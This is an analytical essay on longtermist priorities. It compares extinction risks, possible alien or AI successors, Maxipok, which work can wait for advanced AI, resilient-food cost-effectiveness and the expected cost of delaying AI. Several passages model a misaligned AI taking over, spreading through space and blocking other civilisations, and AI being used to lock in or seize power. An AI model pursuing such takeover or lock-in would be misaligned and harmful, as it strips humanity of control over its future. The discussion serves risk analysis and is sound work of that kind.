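Intelligent life might also return after a human extinction not caused by AI. A pathogen that killed only humans would leave chimpanzees and other primates, from which another technological species might evolve. It might also leave digital minds able to maintain themselves. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs would kill nearly all land animals heavier than about 25 kilograms, so another technological species would take longer to evolve. But humans evolved from small survivors of that impact in about 66 million years, and the Earth should remain habitable for several hundred million more.

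Suppose another technological species has a 40 percent chance of evolving after a pandemic and a 10 percent chance after an asteroid impact. If it would create as much value as humans would have, the pandemic destroys 60 percent of the expected value and the asteroid destroys 90 percent. But the new species would also have to get through its own arrival of AI, which humanity has already done by the time the argument about stubborn risks applies. If it had a 50 percent chance of doing so, and then created only half as much value as humans would have, the pandemic would destroy 90 percent of the expected value rather than 60.

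Life on Earth took about four billion years to produce a species capable of space travel, and has done so only once. The chance that another such species would evolve after human extinction therefore reduces the expected loss only modestly, unless one is confident that evolution tends to produce intelligence.

Civilisations elsewhere could make a much larger difference by settling the stars that humanity never reached. A series of forum posts, which begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, uses this possibility to question the value of preventing extinction. Its central claim is the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, that little value is lost if humanity never becomes a spacefaring civilisation. This combines two other hypotheses:

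- **Civ-Saturation:** other civilisations will eventually claim most of the resources that humanity would have used.
- **Civ-Similarity:** they will create about as much value from those resources as humanity would.

For the first of these, *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* gives a best guess of 84 percent and a conservative estimate of 64 percent. Both figures assume some form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for as well as by what it causes. The series uses a mild version, in which your choice also determines what any exact copies of you choose. A universe full of civilisations would probably contain more copies of humanity, so the choice would have more effects there, and the theory gives such universes extra weight. Someone who counts only the effects their own action causes should not rely on the 84 percent figure.

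*The Convergent Path to the Stars* begins its case for similarity with the Mediocrity Principle, under which we should expect humanity's future civilisation and others to produce similar value unless we have information that distinguishes them. Since nobody can predict what a civilisation will do over billions of years, humanity would have to look very unusual to justify a different estimate. The series' author guesses that other civilisations would create 95 to 99 percent as much value per unit of resources as humanity, but uses 90 percent to be cautious.

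Multiplying 84 percent by 90 percent gives about 75 percent. Extinction would then destroy about a quarter of the value that humanity's civilisation would have created, so preventing it would be worth about 75 percent less than the usual calculation implies. Using the conservative 64 percent instead of 84 percent, the reduction is about 58 percent.

These figures are very uncertain. The author's 80 percent confidence interval for the value of other civilisations runs from a quarter of humanity's value to twice humanity's value. At the lower end, other civilisations would replace only about a fifth of what humanity would have created. At the upper end, they would use the resources better than humanity, so human extinction would increase the total value created.

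*Parfit Singer Aliens* includes a reply that a variety of spacefaring species might be more resilient and interesting than a single one. Humanity's descendants might also have kinds of experience that no other species has. If so, another civilisation could take over humanity's resources without fully replacing it. Other critics object that people can influence what humans do but not what aliens do. The series' author answers that the hypothesis is about expected value, not control. These points can both be correct, because aliens might replace most of the average value of a human future while people could still raise its value well above that average.

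### When the successor blocks everyone else

A misaligned AI that spread through space would occupy stars that other civilisations could have used, and it could prevent another intelligent species from evolving on Earth. If it created nothing of value itself, all the value would be lost. By the series' estimate, an asteroid would destroy only a quarter of the value, so the AI takeover would be four times as bad, the opposite of what Barnett's argument suggests.

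Not every AI catastrophe would have this effect. An AI system might become able to destroy humanity before it could run mines, factories and power stations without human help. If it then broke down, it would leave the stars free for others, much as an asteroid would.

The series therefore suggests putting less effort into preventing extinction and more into making sure that any civilisation that leaves the Earth is aligned. In a scenario it models with even odds of aligning AI, work on preventing nuclear and biological extinction is worth 56 percent as much as an equal effort on alignment if nobody else would use humanity's share of the stars, and 14 percent as much if others would replace 75 percent of the value.

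These considerations can reverse the ranking of risks after advanced AI arrives. Suppose the probability per century is 0.1 percent for non-AI extinction and 0.04 percent for an AI takeover, in line with the argument's fourth premise. The last two columns show each probability multiplied by the share of the future's value that the event would destroy.

| Assumption | Share destroyed by extinction | Share destroyed by takeover | Expected loss from extinction | Expected loss from takeover |
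|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are total losses | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| AI successors create 80% as much value as humans | 100% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.008% |
| Others replace 75% of the value unless AI blocks them | 25% | 100% | 0.025% | 0.04% |
| AI successors create a future twice as bad as ours would be good | 100% | 300% | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The probabilities are the same in every row, but non-AI extinction is the larger problem in the first two rows and AI takeover is the larger problem in the last two. If both events are total losses, permanently halving the non-AI risk raises the value of the future by 56 percent, and halving the AI risk raises it by 17 percent. If others would replace 75 percent of the value, halving the non-AI risk raises it by 24 percent and halving the AI risk by 44 percent.

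So the fourth premise, that AI risk falls below the stubborn non-AI risks, isn't enough by itself. The non-AI risks must also remain larger after each risk is weighted by how much value it would destroy. Someone who thinks humanity's survival matters for its own sake, regardless of who might replace it, would weight AI and non-AI risks more equally.

### Large losses without a catastrophe

A civilisation could also survive indefinitely and achieve much less than it might have. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, under which people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule covers more than extinction, but it leaves out modest improvements to a civilisation that survives.

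MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper published by Forethought, argue that this omission could be very costly. They divide the gain from an action into two parts:

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if civilisation avoids one. The subscript x stands for taking the action, and b for a baseline in which the effort is wasted. The part before the plus sign is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, and the part after it is the gain from improving the future that follows survival.

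In their main example, terrorists have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian rule and make the future 5 percent less valuable. If a future without the government is worth 1, creating the government gains 0.01 by preventing extinction and loses 0.05 through authoritarian rule. Someone following Maxipok would still create the government, even though the loss is larger than the gain.

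This conclusion depends on the risk lasting only one century. Suppose instead that the weapons pose a 1 percent risk in every century, and that all other risks add 0.1 percent per century. The future is then worth about 90 centuries without the government and about 950 with it, even after the 5 percent loss.

#### Is the future all or nothing?

Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three reasons for believing it.

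One objection is that any reasonably good civilisation might eventually discover what is valuable and pursue it. The reply is that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind. Wealthy people might also have mistaken moral views and spend vast resources acting on them, for instance by building endless temples to their favoured god.

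Value might also have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. Many people would consider a hundred billion happy, free people at peace to be close to the best possible future. But there doesn't seem to be a limit to how bad a future could be, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Futures could then range from good to appallingly bad, and making the worst ones less bad could matter as much as survival.

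The remaining reason is that the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that all other futures are nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. They point out that different groups might control different parts of space, so the total value would depend on how much space went to the groups that used it best. If the best use were a thousand times as valuable as the others, raising that share from 1 to 2 percent would nearly double the value of the future without preventing any catastrophe.

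Such improvements affect long-run value only if they last. MacAskill and Assadi think some form of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued. The first division of space could also become permanent if settlers can defend a star system against much stronger attackers. Even a temporary change could have lasting effects. For example, a dictator who held power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then obtain AI that made his rule permanent.

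If they are right, residual extinction risk is only one of the factors that determine the future's value. In the formula pv/n, a lock-in that halves v, the value of each century, reduces that total as much as doubling n would. Likewise, an improvement that doubles v adds as much as halving n, and v might vary by far more than a factor of two. Lock-in also affects which work is urgent, because it could soon rule out some choices.

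#### What the critics reply

Some critics think the paper attacks too strong a version of Maxipok. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so the fair test is whether people who follow it do better than people who follow another rule. A weaker form of Dichotomy might also be enough to support Maxipok. Perhaps most lock-ins with predictable, lasting harm would leave less than a tenth of the value that civilisation could have achieved. Those lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, which Maxipok already recommends preventing. This argument supports Maxipok, but not the claim that extinction risk alone determines long-run value, since many of those catastrophes would leave everyone alive.

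Another criticism is that dividing space could support Dichotomy. If a vast number of groups each controlled a small part of it, their successes and failures would average out, and the total value would be hard to influence. Surviving until the division would then matter most. MacAskill and Assadi's argument is stronger if a few large groups divide space, because a change in one group's share or values would then noticeably alter the total.

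Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. Rival governments can all see the benefit of not destroying the world, but they may fight over which values or institutions to make permanent. But it isn't always clear how to follow the rule. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, points out that people disagree about whether slowing AI development or pressing ahead would lower existential risk.

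These other improvements matter more when civilisation is more likely to survive. In a forum comment, MacAskill imagines someone who expects a 90 percent chance of an AI takeover and thinks other problems will halve the value of any future that avoids one. The expected value is then 5 percent of what it could be. Eliminating the takeover risk would raise it to 50 percent, while solving all the other problems would raise it only to 10 percent. With a takeover risk of 10 percent, the expected value starts at 45 percent. Eliminating that risk would again raise it to 50 percent, but solving the other problems would raise it to 90 percent.

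## What should be done before advanced AI, and what can wait?

If civilisation will probably survive the arrival of AI, improving what comes afterwards could be worth more than making that arrival even safer. But AI may later solve some of the remaining problems far more easily than people can today, and people don't yet understand other problems well enough to do much about them. Researchers and donors disagree about what this implies for their current work.

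### Where to put effort now

One view is that work on AI should come first because if the arrival of advanced AI ends in catastrophe, earlier progress against pandemics or nuclear war will have made no difference to the long-run future, and if it goes well, AI will help with whatever problems remain. AI is also the largest single danger in Ord's table, and advanced AI may be only years away.

Jones (2025) argues in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that even people who care only about those alive today should want to spend far more on AI safety. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction and concludes that society should spend 15.8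 percent of its income for a decade on reducing that chance.

That share depends on how much spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, a figure nobody has measured. He also notes that the same method applies to asteroids and climate change, so his result supports spending more on AI safety but doesn't justify abandoning work on other risks.

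The claim that AI determines everything is too strong. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 10, other work keeps nine tenths of its expected value. A full-scale nuclear war would also undo most of today's work, but hardly anyone thinks everyone should drop what they are doing to prevent one.

Another view is that people should leave most other risks to future AI. If AI will soon be able to do a year of research in an afternoon, a researcher who spends a year on the same question now has wasted that year, unless somebody needs the answer sooner. This argument is most convincing for work that is mainly thinking, such as calculating orbits or designing vaccines. It is less convincing where progress also needs factories, clinical trials, new laws or public consent, and in political disputes, where AI will help both sides.

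The argument for waiting also applies to AI safety, since AI may eventually do most alignment research. Few people think this makes present alignment research pointless, so AI's future ability to work on a problem isn't enough reason to postpone it.

A more cautious group would keep working on other risks because AI may arrive slowly and unevenly. It might transform software within months but take decades to change hospitals, armies and farms. Past predictions of sudden transformation have been wrong. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected the century to end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government, unless something unforeseeable happened. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons stayed important throughout the nuclear age. A field that shuts down to wait for AI would also lose its experts and be unable to replace them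 quickly if AI came late.

This group has a good answer to the objection that AI will make other work useless, but a weaker answer to the objection that AI safety is a better use of the money. A biosecurity project could keep 90 percent of its value after we account for AI and still achieve much less per dollar than an AI safety project.

A newer position is that people should turn to shaping the world after AI. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a shift of this kind among people who care most about the far future. Many of them now worry more about a small group using AI to seize power than about extinction. She gives three changes in the world that might justify this:

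- AI systems understand what people want better than many researchers expected ten years ago, so alignment looks more promising.
- AI is progressing gradually enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, but too fast for governments to adapt.
- The US government is less willing to regulate AI, and respects the separation of powers less, than she would have expected.

In a comment on her post, MacAskill estimates a less than 1 percent chance that an event by 2100 will permanently prevent life from Earth from spreading to the stars. He thinks AI would settle space even if it had disempowered humanity, and that another technological species would probably evolve after a biological catastrophe. He estimates a more than 50 percent chance that an event by 2100 will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation, but a lower chance of such an event with effects people could predict.

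MacAskill also reports a survey of 16 people at a meeting on existential security in February 2026. They ranked areas of work for a highly capable person who could succeed in any of them. Concentration of human power through AI came first and misaligned AI second. Biological risk came fifth, and space governance came ninth and last. MacAskill warns that the sample was tiny and that respondents may not have been typical even of that meeting.

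His figure of less than 1 percent also counts AI systems and future species as adequate continuations of life on Earth. Someone who cares whether humans survive should expect a larger loss. Hutchinson is unsure how far to follow the shift, since the effects of most human actions fade within years or centuries, whereas extinction is permanent. She suspects that some people changed their minds for social reasons, such as the public finding a seizure of power more believable than extinction.

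Another commenter, Ben Millwood, replies that preventing extinction has a vast effect only if later risk is very low. If settling space makes it that low, settlement might preserve ideas and institutions as well as it preserves the species. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people can make only survival permanent, but it doesn't show that anyone knows which institutions to preserve.

### A test for what can wait

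People who hold any of these views still need to know which particular projects are urgent. Four questions help to sort them:

1. Could the catastrophe happen before AI can help to prevent it?
2. Will a decision soon become hard to reverse?
3. Will AI labour make the work much cheaper later?
4. Would a cut in risk made now last?

If the catastrophe could happen soon, or a decision will soon be hard to reverse, work left until AI makes it easier may come too late. If neither is true and AI will make the work easier, waiting makes sense. A protection that fades before advanced AI arrives can still help civilisation survive until then, but it won't lower the risk per century afterwards.

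Postponing a project adds a risk of catastrophe roughly equal to the yearly risk, times the number of years, times the share of the risk that the project would remove. If a project would halve a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, postponing it for ten years adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe. But the project might then cost a tenth as much, and funders could use the money for something else in the meantime.

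| Work | Catastrophe before AI can help? | Hard to reverse soon? | Much cheaper with AI? | Would a cut last? | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | Very unlikely | No | Yes | For decades, then it needs new surveys | Mostly wait |
| Biodefence | Yes | Sometimes | Research yes, construction and laws less so | Partly | Start the slow parts |
| Nuclear risk | Yes | Sometimes | Only a little | Uncertain | Act |
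| Dangerous physics experiments | Almost certainly not | Not yet | Yes | A rule might | Mostly wait |
| Rules for space settlement | No | Perhaps soon after AI arrives | Research yes, agreement less so | Possibly for a very long time | Prepare |

Asteroid detection is the clearest case for waiting. The chance that an asteroid over 1 kilometre across will hit the Earth is 1 in 120,000 for the coming century, or about 1 in 1.2 million for the next ten years, and most impacts near that size would not end civilisation. AI should make it much easier to find faint objects in telescope images. Present surveys are still worth continuing because smaller asteroids can destroy a city, but that risk has little to do with the long-run future.

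How dangerous it is to delay biodefence depends heavily on whose risk estimate is right. If the risk is spread evenly across the century, Ord's figure for engineered pandemics implies a chance of about 1 in 300 over ten years, while the lowest estimate Williams collected implies about 1 in 100,000. AI could also make the next decade more dangerous than average by helping attackers before defenders are ready.

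The test also gives different results for different parts of biodefence. AI will probably design vaccines and analyse samples far more cheaply than people do now. But someone has to stockpile protective masks and install air filters in hospitals before an outbreak. Factories and laws take years, so work on them should also begin before anyone needs them. Some decisions are also irreversible. For example, nobody could recall mirror bacteria once they had spread in the wild. This favours starting early on physical protection and on limits to the most dangerous research, while leaving much of the design work to AI.

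Nuclear war could happen at any time, and AI labour would make prevention only slightly easier because the main obstacle is getting governments to agree. Some decisions would be difficult to undo, such as giving AI systems a role in launching missiles. But progress made now might not last. A government might abandon an arms treaty if AI gave its rival a new military advantage, or build thousands of warheads once AI made them cheap.

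Much of the long-run value of nuclear work may therefore come from helping the world get through the arrival of AI. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a war between great powers could raise the risk from AI even if it did not threaten civilisation directly. Governments at war would find it much harder to agree on limits to AI and would have strong reasons to deploy poorly tested systems. Diplomats who prevented such a war would raise p, the chance of getting through the arrival of AI, even if they had no lasting effect on nuclear risk.

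Research on dangerous physics experiments can wait because no planned accelerator is likely to cause vacuum decay, and AI could greatly improve our understanding of the question. The main reason to do some preparation now is that expert calculations can be wrong. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The test did not endanger civilisation, but it shows why someone independent should check the safety case for an unprecedented experiment. A rule requiring this check would take little effort to adopt now, and it would become more important if AI sped up physics so much that experiments followed discoveries within months.

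It is harder to say whether rules for settling space can wait. No settlement could cause a catastrophe before AI arrives, and AI could do most of the research on which rules would work. But AI might also make interstellar ships possible soon afterwards, and the first settlers could spread their values with them. When a reader raised this danger, Hutchinson replied that faster probes would probably overtake the early ones. Even so, governments might find it easier to agree before anyone knows which country would lead the race. An agreement to postpone claims on other star systems would let governments choose the rules later, but it would be useful only if governments and AI systems kept to it once settlement became possible.

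The test assumes that people have some idea when advanced AI will arrive. If they postpone a project because they expect AI in ten years, and it takes forty, they face four times the risk they expected and may have lost the specialists they need to restart. If they go ahead and AI comes early, they have wasted some money. The extra risk from waiting is still tiny for asteroids, but for pathogens and nuclear war it is large enough to favour starting now.

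### Food and industry compared with AI safety

Work that can't wait may still be a worse use of money than AI safety. A four-person research team has made this comparison for two kinds of disaster. Two of its members, David Denkenberger and Ross Tieman, work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which promotes preparation for such disasters.

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, studied what people could eat if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, need little or no sunlight. The world's food stocks would last about half a year. One estimate is that about 90 percent of the people who survived the war would starve if the sun stayed blocked for five years.

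The model calculates the benefit of preparation by multiplying four numbers: the yearly chance of nuclear war, the number of years the preparation stays useful, the share of the future's value that a war would destroy, and the share of that loss that resilient foods would prevent. In the version that uses inputs from Anders Sandberg, a member of the team, these average about 0.5 percent, 75 years, 7 percent and 20 percent. Their product is about 0.5 percent of the future's value, for an average cost of $40 million.

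The team assumes that about 500 researchers will be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems appear. Doubling the total work would prevent about 3 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Supporting one researcher for a whole career costs about $6 million.

All these numbers are very uncertain, so the team used a Monte Carlo model. In each of 32,000 runs, the model drew every input at random from a range of plausible values and calculated which kind of work achieved more per dollar. The team's confidence that resilient foods are the better investment is the share of runs in which they achieved more.

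*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method for disasters that shut down power grids and factories. A severe solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, cyber attacks, or a pandemic that kept essential staff at home could do this. Protecting the world's grids against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses alone would cost around $100 billion. The paper instead considered cheap backup plans, such as farming without industrial fertiliser, moving food by sail and animal power, and using shortwave radio to tell people what to do.

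The table gives the team's confidence that preparing for each disaster is more cost-effective than AI safety.

| Use of money | Inputs partly from a survey or poll | Sandberg's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Food, next dollar | 98% | 99% |
| Food, 100-millionth dollar | 84% | 93% |
| Loss of industry, next dollar | over 99% | 99% |
| Loss of industry, 30-millionth dollar | 88% | 50% |

The team's estimates favor the next dollar over later ones largely because they assume that each doubling of total spending adds the same benefit. By 2022 people had spent under $1 million directly on preparing resilient foods, so the next dollar is estimated to be about 25 times as cost-effective as the 100-millionth on Sandberg's inputs, and nearly 70 times in the version that uses the survey.

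The results depend heavily on the judgement of people close to the project. For the food study, ALLFED surveyed 32 researchers and received eight replies, including two from people who co-wrote the paper and four from people affiliated with ALLFED. On average, the respondents thought that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 42 percent of the future's value, six times Sandberg's figure. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that these replies, and the wording of the questions, probably favour resilient foods. The second version of each model does not use the survey, but Sandberg also co-wrote both papers. The poll for the industry study reached a wider group, participants at an effective altruism conference, who were not necessarily experts on power grids.

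Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century provides an outside check. At 0.5 percent a year, the chance of a nuclear war within a century is about 39 percent. If a war destroys 7 percent of the future's value, the expected loss is nearly 3 percent per century, almost 30 times what Ord's estimate implies. Part of the gap arises because Ord counts only permanent and drastic losses. But Sandberg's inputs also give Ord's figure if the chance of war and the damage from it are both at the bottom of Sandberg's ranges.

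Using Sandberg's inputs, the next dollar spent on food is on average 100 times as cost-effective as AI safety, and the 100-millionth dollar is 4 times as cost-effective. If the danger from nuclear war were 30 times smaller, the next dollar would still be about three times as cost-effective as AI safety, but the 100-millionth would be only about an eighth as cost-effective.

The arrival of AI could also reduce the benefits. Denkenberger and colleagues accept that advanced AI would end the period in which resilient foods are useful, either by destroying humanity or by providing better protection. If that happened within five years, preparation would be useful for only a fifteenth of the 75 years that Sandberg assumes on average. With his inputs, the next dollar spent on resilient foods would again do more good than one spent on AI safety, by a factor of about seven, but the 100-millionth dollar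 would do less.

Denkenberger and colleagues report that the food result reverses only if the three to five most important inputs all take pessimistic values. This makes errors within their chosen ranges less worrying, but the ranges themselves or the structure of the model could still be wrong. They say that this possibility greatly reduces their confidence. The AI estimates are also old. Both papers predate ChatGPT, and the food paper puts current spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year.

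The case for spending money on food is much stronger for the first few million dollars than for the last. It doesn't imply that the world should spend more on food than on AI. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* states in its forum version that AI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total.

### The cost of a slower arrival

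If AI safety work needs more time, companies and governments could slow AI development, but the world would then stay exposed for longer to the dangers that AI would reduce.

Ord roughly estimated the total existential risk for the century at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10. If AI and non-AI risks are independent, this implies a non-AI risk of about 7.4 percent (0.9 × 0.926 ≈ 5/6). His estimates for the individual non-AI risks add up to slightly more, about 9 percent, because he used round numbers.

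A risk of 7.4 percent per century is about 0.074 percentage points a year, so a two-year delay adds about 0.15 points of risk. If the risks are added together, the delay leaves total risk unchanged if it lowers a 10 percent AI risk to 9.85 percent, a relative cut of only 1.5 percent.

This assumes that AI would eliminate all other risks as soon as it arrived. More generally, let m be the non-AI risk per century before AI and n the risk afterwards. A delay of t years costs about

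t(m − n)/100.

If AI would not lower other risks, m equals n and the added risk is zero, because the world would face the same non-AI danger in those two years with or without AI.

| Non-AI risk during the delay | Effect of AI on that risk | Cost of a two-year delay | AI risk at which the delay breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.074% a year | Eliminates it | 0.15 points | 9.85% |
| 0.074% a year | Halves it | 0.07 points | 9.93% |
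| 0.074% a year | Leaves it unchanged | None | 10% |
| 0.074% a year | Doubles it | A gain of 0.15 points | 10.15% |
| 0.74% a year | Eliminates it | 1.5 points | 8.5% |

The argument about stubborn risks therefore weakens the case for hurrying to build advanced AI, because if wars and pathogens would remain almost as dangerous afterwards, AI would offer little protection against them. The case for hurrying is strongest if AI would make everything else safe.

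The last row of the table assumes that the period just before advanced AI arrives is unusually dangerous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that systems slightly short of advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, control drone swarms or destabilise governments, or could provoke a major war. If non-AI risk were ten times its average level during the delay, AI risk would have to fall by 15 percent in relative terms for the delay to be worthwhile.

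#### How long to wait

In a similar comparison in 2022, McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built that year would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. State risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change added only about 0.003 percentage points a year on Ord's figures, some 300 times less. He concluded that a long delay would clearly be worthwhile if these were the only other dangers.

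McAleese argues that the case for speeding up AI depends on engineered pandemics, nanotechnology and other dangerous inventions, which together carry an existential risk of about 8 percent this century. He treats these as step risks and repeats Bostrom's argument that if we face AI first, it could help with the others. He would prefer to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, so that advanced AI arrives before the dangerous technologies without being developed any sooner.

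Engineered pathogens are arguably also a state risk. But even if the whole 8 percent accumulated steadily, it would add only about 0.08 percentage points of risk a year, less than a tenth of the benefit McAleese expects from another year of alignment research. Developing advanced AI sooner would reduce total risk only if several dangerous inventions were about to arrive, or if alignment research achieved much less than he guessed.

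A longer delay could also increase AI risk in ways the simple comparison omits. McAleese notes that computers keep getting cheaper, so waiting could let many more groups build advanced AI, including some that can't afford a safety team. A government could reduce this problem by limiting both the training of new systems and access to powerful computers.

Civilisation should delay advanced AI as long as another year of waiting lowers AI risk by more than it adds in other risks. Suppose AI risk starts at 10 percent and halves every ten years, while non-AI risk stays at 0.074 percent a year until advanced AI eliminates it. It would then be best to stop waiting after a little over 30 years, when AI risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If safety progressed more slowly, civilisation would have to accept a higher AI risk when it stopped waiting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the same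 two kinds of risk and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival would accept an even higher risk.

#### Why permanent stagnation is different

In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) make an economic case for faster technological progress that seems to conflict with this one. They argue that speeding up all technology together would usually lower the total risk, because civilisation would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology and would sooner reach the point in Aschenbrenner's growth model where a rich society spends enough on safety for risk to fall.

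Goff (2025) explains that the argument depends on the difference between state and transition risks. Suppose civilisation has to pass through ten levels of technology, with a state risk of 0.1 percent a year at each. If each level takes ten years, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. If each takes five, the total is about 4.9 percent. If entering each level instead carries a 1 percent transition risk, the total is about 9.6 percent at either speed. If moving faster doubled each transition risk to 2 percent, the total would rise to about 18 percent.

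A later abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) emphasises that stagnation is not safe if risky technology already exists. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out a short delay. At a risk of 7.4 percent per century, a civilisation would last only about 13 centuries on average if it stopped developing forever, but it would lose almost nothing by pausing for two years.

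The model also has limited relevance to accelerating AI alone. Aschenbrenner and Trammell consider an acceleration of all technologies, including protective ones, whereas a race to build AI speeds up one dangerous technology ahead of the others. They accept that sufficiently bad policy, or enough danger from acceleration itself, would reverse their conclusion. Shulman criticized Aschenbrenner's earlier version on grounds similar to Thorstad's, arguing that the world does not choose its safety policy together in the common interest. A reader quotes this criticism under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*.

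#### Living people and future generations

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers the question in terms of the interests of people already alive. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could stop ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Building it immediately would then raise their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

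That figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, a delay is often worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. In many cases he recommends moving quickly until developers have a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest during the pause because researchers could study the real system.

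These results depend heavily on whether the goal is to benefit people alive now or the long-run future. If people have 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5 percent of them die each year, and each loses the chance of a much longer life. The yearly existential risk from non-AI causes is only 0.074 percent on Ord's figures. On Bostrom's simple assumptions, a two-year delay would have to cut AI risk from 10 percent to about 5.5 percent to benefit people alive now. The delay would only have to cut the risk to 9.85 percent to benefit the long-run future.

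In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom answers, in a discussion of the paper, that he sees the interests of existing people as only one part of a more complicated moral view. He left the analysis of future generations' interests to later work, so the paper's short delays are not advice on how to protect the long-run future. In a 2003 paper, he concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile for future generations if they lowered existential risk.

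#### An extra year or two

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development enough to gain "an extra year or two". By Ord's figures, that would add at most 0.07 to 0.15 percentage points of non-AI risk. Serious safety work during the delay could plausibly lower AI risk by more than that, even if it achieved only a small part of what McAleese expected.

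It is much less certain that anyone can achieve the delay. If only the most careful companies slow down, less careful companies will build advanced AI nearly as soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei therefore calls for companies to coordinate, governments to cooperate, and outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

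Ord is more hopeful about governments. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because the danger will become easier to see as systems improve. But if they agreed only after the danger was obvious, the delay would fall in the period when Bostrom expects other risks to be rising. The delay could still be worthwhile, since Bostrom also expects safety research to be most productive then, but a two-year delay would have to achieve more then than it would today.
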